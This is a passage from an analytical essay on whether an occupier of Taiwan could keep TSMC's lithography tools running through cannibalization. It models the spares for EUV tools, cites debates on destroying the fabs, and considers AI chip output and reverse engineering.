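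The comparison with the 737 has a serious weakness, though. Russian airlines buy parts from aircraft retired in other countries. In a war over Taiwan, an embargo would probably cover mainland China as well, so the 350 scanners there would need parts at the same time as the seized ones. If each scanner uses up one laser chamber a year, the mainland alone would need 350 a year, and stripping a scanner yields only one. Cannibalization could supply lenses, stages and circuit boards for a long time, but China would have to rebuild or make the laser chambers.

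China may face part of this problem without a war. The MATCH Act, a bill in the US Congress, would ban exports of all immersion DUV tools to China and further restrict servicing there (van Gerven, 2026, *US bill targets ASML’s immersion business in China with expanded export curbs*). @lithos_graphein reports that by November 2026 the Senate's defence bill included a version that would end the servicing altogether. If it passes and the Netherlands goes along with it, Chinese plants will provide the first good evidence of how long modern DUV tools last without ASML. They will also have had time to learn how to maintain the tools themselves before any seizure.

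### EUV tools

The EUV tools are much more like the F-14. According to a Bloomberg story in the Bangkok Post, ASML had shipped more than 200 of them by May 2024, all to customers outside China. Besides TSMC, the main owners are Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea and Intel and Micron in the United States. None is likely to sell parts to an occupier of Taiwan, and all depend on ASML's goodwill.

There may be one exception. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department told ASML that it suspected an EUV tool had reached China. *ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China* (Gilli, Gilli and colleagues, 2026) reports that ASML denied this and that no supporting evidence is public. Even if the suspicion is correct, one tool would add little to the supply of parts.

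In some ways, an occupier would be worse off than Iran. By 1984 Iran had 15 F-14s it could fly and 55 idle ones, and for almost three decades after the revolution smugglers could still find parts in the US Navy's surplus. An occupier would have no idle EUV tools at first, so any tool it stripped for parts would be one it could otherwise have used.

China would have one advantage over Iran, which had nobody who had ever built a radar like the F-14's. In China's own EUV project, former ASML engineers have already built a working light source. They would be the obvious candidates to repair captured tools, and they might be able to make some parts.

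Other machines in the EUV process have the same weakness. Tokyo Electron supplies essentially all the equipment that coats wafers for EUV exposure and develops the pattern afterwards, according to Gilli and colleagues. Another Japanese company, Lasertec, has a near-monopoly on tools that inspect EUV masks with EUV light. An occupier that learned to maintain ASML's machines could still lose its EUV production if one of these other machines failed.

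### A scenario with 20 EUV tools

A simple model shows how output might change over time. Take a seized fab with 20 EUV tools, no new parts and no limits on cannibalization. Suppose that the tools are intact and nobody has disabled them remotely, that the necessary chemicals keep arriving, and that enough process engineers stay. The other assumptions are:

- Each working tool runs 8,000 hours a year.
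- The fab has 80 droplet generators, the part that produces the stream of tin: one in each tool and three spares per tool.
- Staff can refurbish half of the generators that wear out.
- A generator lasts 700 hours under harsh wear, which is ASML's figure from 2019, and 2,100 hours under mild wear.
- Each tool also has two other faults a year that destroy a part nobody in China can repair. These faults strike at random among 50 types of part, and the only spares are in the other tools.
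- Staff keep the collector mirrors clean, so that the tools do not slow down.

Cannibalization works well against the other faults. Without it, each fault would permanently disable a tool, leaving only about three of the 20 running after a year. With it, the first broken tool can supply the 49 types of part that still work. The number of idle tools then equals the number of failures of whichever type fails most. The fab would have about 35 of these faults in the first year, and that type would probably fail three times, so about 17 tools would still run.

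It does much less for the droplet generators, because every tool wears them out. S7 had the same difficulty with its A320neo engines. Refurbishing half of the worn generators doubles their average life, to 1,400 hours under harsh wear and 4,200 under mild wear. The 80 generators can therefore provide

80 × 1,400 ÷ 8,000 = 14 tool-years

under harsh wear, where a tool-year is one tool running for a year, and 42 tool-years under mild wear. Running all 20 tools for three years would take 60.

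Combining the two kinds of failure gives these averages:

| Months after the seizure | Tools running, mild wear | Tools running, harsh wear |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 6 | 18 | 18 |
| 12 | 17 | 2 |
| 18 | 16 | 0 |
| 24 | 15 | 0 |
| 30 | 6 | 0 |
| 36 | 2 | 0 |

If the EUV tools are the bottleneck, the fab's wafer output falls in proportion. Over the three years it would process about 68 per cent of its normal number of wafers under mild wear and 23 per cent under harsh wear. Its output of working chips would probably fall further, because worn or badly adjusted tools also lower the yield.

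In both cases, output holds up fairly well until the spare generators run out, then collapses within months. Russian airlines avoided this because they had other sources of parts, which this fab lacks.

Changing one assumption at a time in the harsh case shows how much each one matters:

| Assumption | Tool-years the generators can provide |
|---|---|
| Original harsh case | 14 |
| Staff can't refurbish any generators | 7 |
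| Twice as many spares | 24.5 |
| Generators last three times as long | 42 |
| Staff refurbish nine out of ten | 70 |

The share of worn parts that local staff can refurbish matters most. If they could refurbish nine out of ten, the generators would last the whole three years, and about 14 tools would still be running at the end under either wear rate. ASML refurbishes about that share of its parts overall, but there is no public evidence that anyone in China can do the same for EUV parts.

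The model probably underestimates how many tools the other faults would stop, because some types of part fail far more often than others. If the faults were concentrated in ten types of part instead of 50, about 14 tools would be running after a year in the mild case, rather than 17. The model also assumes that staff always identify the faulty part correctly. If the chemicals ran out or someone disabled the tools, output would be zero no matter how many generators the fab had.

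### Full production

In October 2022 Chen Ming-tong, then head of Taiwan's National Security Bureau, told lawmakers that China would gain nothing by taking over TSMC's plants. Tom's Hardware quoted him as saying that without ASML's equipment and other key components, "there is no way TSMC can continue its production". The Edge Singapore reported that the United States and other countries could therefore stop production without destroying the plants.

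For full production of advanced chips over several years, Chen is very likely right. Even the mild case loses a quarter of its EUV tools in two years and most of the rest in the third. His statement is too strong for the first few months, when a fab with spare parts, chemicals and willing staff could keep working. (Yadav and Reason cite another of Chen's remarks, that a captured golden hen would lay no golden eggs, as a sign that Taiwan prefers sabotage. But he was talking about suppliers.)

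Chen was responding to American proposals to destroy the fabs. A 2021 paper in the *U.S. Army War College Quarterly* had suggested a "targeted scorched-earth strategy" to deter an invasion, and Robert O'Brien, a former US national security adviser, later took up the idea. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Threatening to Destroy TSMC Is Unnecessary and Counterproductive* argues that the threat would not deter an invasion, because China wanted Taiwan long before the island had a chip industry. It adds that talk of destruction helps Chinese propaganda and could weaken Taiwan's will to resist, and that the United States could make the fabs useless by barring American companies from supporting them.

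The third objection relies too heavily on American companies. Applied Materials, Lam and KLA, the three the article names, all withdrew from YMTC, which recovered without them. An occupier might therefore still be able to run much of a fab under an American ban alone. The Netherlands and Japan would have to join the ban, at least for the EUV tools and the machines around them.

Other analysts give more weight to this wider group of countries. In 2022 Defense Priorities, a Washington think tank that favours military restraint, called the fabs a "hollow prize" because China could not replace what the United States and its allies supply. *The Chain of Peace* (Pham and Scholten, 2026) compares the suppliers to a testudo, the Roman formation in which soldiers locked their shields. China could capture TSMC, but not the German optics, Dutch lithography tools, Japanese chemicals and American design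 software that it depends on.

Pham and Scholten say this protection weakens as China learns to do without foreign suppliers, and they argue that American export controls speed that up. So far, though, China has replaced the machines that would be easiest to maintain in a seized fab. Its progress will make little difference to full production of the most advanced chips until China can make EUV tools or their parts.

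On the other side, Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, said in 2021 that if China absorbed Taiwan, the United States could go from two generations ahead in chips to perhaps two behind. O'Brien has warned that control of TSMC would make China the OPEC of silicon chips, according to TechSpot's *Former Trump official claims the US would destroy TSMC plants*. In 2022 a Chinese economist called for seizing TSMC if the West imposed sanctions on China like those on Russia.

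These warnings make sense if the plants keep their suppliers, as they might after a takeover without a war. After an invasion, the warnings make sense only if China finds a new source of EUV parts, and neither Iran's experience nor Russia's suggests where it would find one. O'Brien himself doubted that the plants would survive an invasion.

### Smaller output for AI

An occupier might settle for far less than full production. Yadav and Reason warn that China could redirect TSMC's capacity to its own AI industry if skilled staff stayed and key supplies kept arriving. Most weapons can use older chips that China already makes, so AI is the strongest reason to want even a small output from EUV tools.

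A smaller target would make the parts last much longer. Suppose that China captured 100 EUV tools across several fabs, which is a reasonable guess given that TSMC is ASML's largest EUV customer. With three spares for each tool, it would have 400 droplet generators. If it ran only 20 of the tools, under harsh wear and with half of the worn generators refurbished, the supply would last

400 × 1,400 ÷ (20 × 8,000) = 3.5 years.

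Even if nobody could refurbish a single generator, it would last about 21 months. The other 80 tools would be stripped for all other parts. Iran did roughly the same with its F-14s, and this is the strongest reason to think a seized chip industry might keep producing something.

In normal use, an EUV tool makes more than half a million wafer exposures a year. If an AI processor needs 20 EUV exposures, and a wafer holds 60 processors of which half work, 20 tools could make 15 million processors a year. Worse yields and stoppages might cut that by 90 per cent, but 1.5 million would still be useful to a country whose AI companies are short of chips. DeepSeek's chief executive has called access to advanced chips the company's biggest challenge (Powers-Riggs and Bresnick, 2025, *Taiwan’s Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target*).

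An occupier can scale down only so far, though. Iran could keep one F-14 flying with one set of parts, but a fab needs at least one working machine for every step, along with clean air, pure water and steady power, even if it makes only a few wafers a week. The finished processors also need memory chips and advanced packaging, which involve other plants and suppliers.

China can also make AI chips with DUV tools. It has pushed these tools towards 5 nm-class production, but the chips are larger, yields are lower and production takes longer, according to Stokel-Walker (2026) in *China can make advanced chips without EUV, but the bill keeps growing*. An occupier could use the captured DUV tools the same way after the EUV tools failed. These extra DUV tools might be worth more to China than a few years of declining EUV output.

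China might also benefit even if the seized fabs produced nothing. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick argue that China might act to cut off American AI companies' supply of Taiwanese chips if it thought it was falling irrevocably behind in AI. They do not expect the United States to become meaningfully independent of Taiwan's chip industry before 2030. According to Tom's Hardware, one semiconductor analyst has suggested that China would rather destroy TSMC than capture it. If either theory is right, doubts about whether the fabs would run do little to deter China. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick still consider politics the most important influence on China's decision.

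### Studying the captured tools

An occupier could also take the tools apart to learn how to build its own. Gilli and colleagues think that having an EUV tool could speed up China's work on components and subsystems and reveal some of ASML's design choices. It would not give China the experience of making hundreds of thousands of parts work together, or relationships with the suppliers that make them. Some of the knowledge also isn't in the machine. Gilli and colleagues describe an ASML engineer who noticed a slight distortion in a cooling hose by touch and prevented a failure that would have stopped the whole tool.

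China's own EUV prototype supports their view so far, since it has not made any chips. Tom's Hardware's *China's reverse-engineered Frankenstein EUV chipmaking tool hasn't produced a single chip* describes it as a patchwork of parts.

But Gilli and colleagues were mainly considering a smuggled tool or a few components, and a captured fleet would be much more useful. With 100 examples of a part to measure, engineers could work out its tolerances almost completely. The occupier would also have working tools, production records and perhaps the people who had run the tools.

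@lithos_graphein thinks the most valuable thing in a lithography tool is the data it generates. ASML uses this data to improve its machines, and even the fab that owns a tool can't see some of it. The writer therefore opposes ending ASML's support for the 350 immersion scanners in China, because Chinese companies would then be free to service them, copy them part by part and collect the data. It is uncertain how much data they could extract or interpret without ASML's software. But if the argument is right about DUV tools in China, it also applies to EUV tools in a seized fab, and an embargo would make the occupier more determined to study them.

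Taking tools apart to study them would compete with chip production only at first. A dismantled tool can't print chips, but an occupier that ran 20 of its 100 tools could dismantle the other 80, and more as the running ones failed. Pham and Scholten cite assessments that China won't have a working EUV tool of its own before 2030, and studying captured tools could shorten the remaining work. Disabling the tools remotely would not prevent this, since engineers can still measure a mirror or a wafer stage in a permanently disabled machine.
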